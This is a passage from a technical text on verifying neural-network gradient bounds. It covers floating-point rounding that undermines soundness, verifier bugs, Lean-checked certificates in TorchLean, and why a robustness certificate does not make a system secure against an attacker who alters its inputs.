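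Some benchmarks check monotonicity, the property that a derivative never changes sign, by comparing the outputs at two inputs without computing a gradient. For a user who only wants to know that a higher income can't hurt an applicant, this method may be available on larger networks sooner than gradient bounds.

### Rounding errors and bugs

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but software rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that a method can correctly bound the exact network and still fail to bound the network as deployed. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. For example, summing 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ can give 0 or 1, and parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. The paper presents networks whose behaviour depends on such details of the environment, and they misled every verifier tested. Running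 the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds.

Rounding can change the gradient of a ReLU network much more than its output. In the worked example, the input (1, 10⁻⁹) gives the first neuron of layer 2 a value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the neuron is on and the gradient is (2, 2). At 32-bit precision, 1 + 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻⁹ both round to 1, so the neuron receives 0 and standard software returns a gradient of (2, 0). The score is wrong by only two billionths, but the second component of the gradient is 0 instead of 2. A certificate for a small enough box around this input would prove that the explanation is always (2, 2), even though the software would show the user (2, 0).

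A cautious method would treat a neuron as uncertain whenever rounding could move its input across zero. This requires a bound on the rounding error for every order in which the hardware might add the terms. The study also mentions the option of fixed-point arithmetic, where the error has a known bound.

The competition's organisers dealt with a similar problem in 2026. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If a counterexample's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the team still gets its points, but nobody can use it to penalise a rival's proof. No such tolerance would work for ReLU gradients, because a tiny discrepancy can make the gradient jump by a large amount.

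Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests them on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and revealed bugs in three established programs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The developers of the library behind the first two then fixed the error. A similar test for gradients could compute the gradient at many random points in the box and check that each one lies within the limits, which would take little computation. The test can't prove that a program is sound, but it would quickly expose, for instance, one that bounded the slope of tanh by the slope's values at the two ends of an interval.

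*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) represents neural networks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The paper proves that the backward pass computes the correct derivative for any supported network whose individual operations have correct derivative rules, though the theorem needs extra conditions at a ReLU's kink. An outside program can search for good bounds, and Lean then only has to check them, so a bug in the search can't produce a false certificate.

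That arrangement suits gradient-range certificates. Checking interval limits takes a few multiplications and comparisons per layer, and checking a branch-and-bound proof means checking each branch and confirming that the branches cover the box. So far, the derivative bounds cover only smooth operations such as tanh and linear layers, which is what the example, a network that solves a differential equation, requires.

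Of 30 properties of digit classifiers, the bounds that Lean checked proved only 6, while an unchecked program proved 13. The checks also used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose behaviour Lean's kernel can't verify. TorchLean includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, but one stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in Python. The proof doesn't cover code that runs on graphics cards.

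### Certified is not the same as secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure, even if all the computations are right. Their main point is that a certificate describes the surroundings of the input that the system received. If an attacker has already altered that input, the certificate describes the surroundings of the altered input, and the result looks the same as it would for an unaltered one.

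The same argument applies to explanations. Suppose an applicant's true data are (1, 0.1), where the gradient is (2, 2), and an attacker changes them to (1, −0.11). The gradient is (2, 0) everywhere in a box of half-width 0.1 around the altered input, so the false explanation gets a perfect certificate.

The guarantee still holds against an attacker whose strength the user knows. If the attacker moved each feature by at most ε, the original input lies in the box of half-width ε around the received one, because the box is symmetric. The original gradient is therefore within the certified limits, and no component differs from the displayed one by more than δᵢ. In the example, the attacker moved x₂ by 0.21, and a box of half-width 0.25 around the altered input would have given the range [0, 2] and exposed the problem. Cullen and colleagues accept this for predictions, but nothing in the certificate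 shows that the attacker respected the limit.

They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and suggest sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access to the model. This is awkward for a loan decision, because the applicant is both the intended reader of the explanation and a possible attacker.
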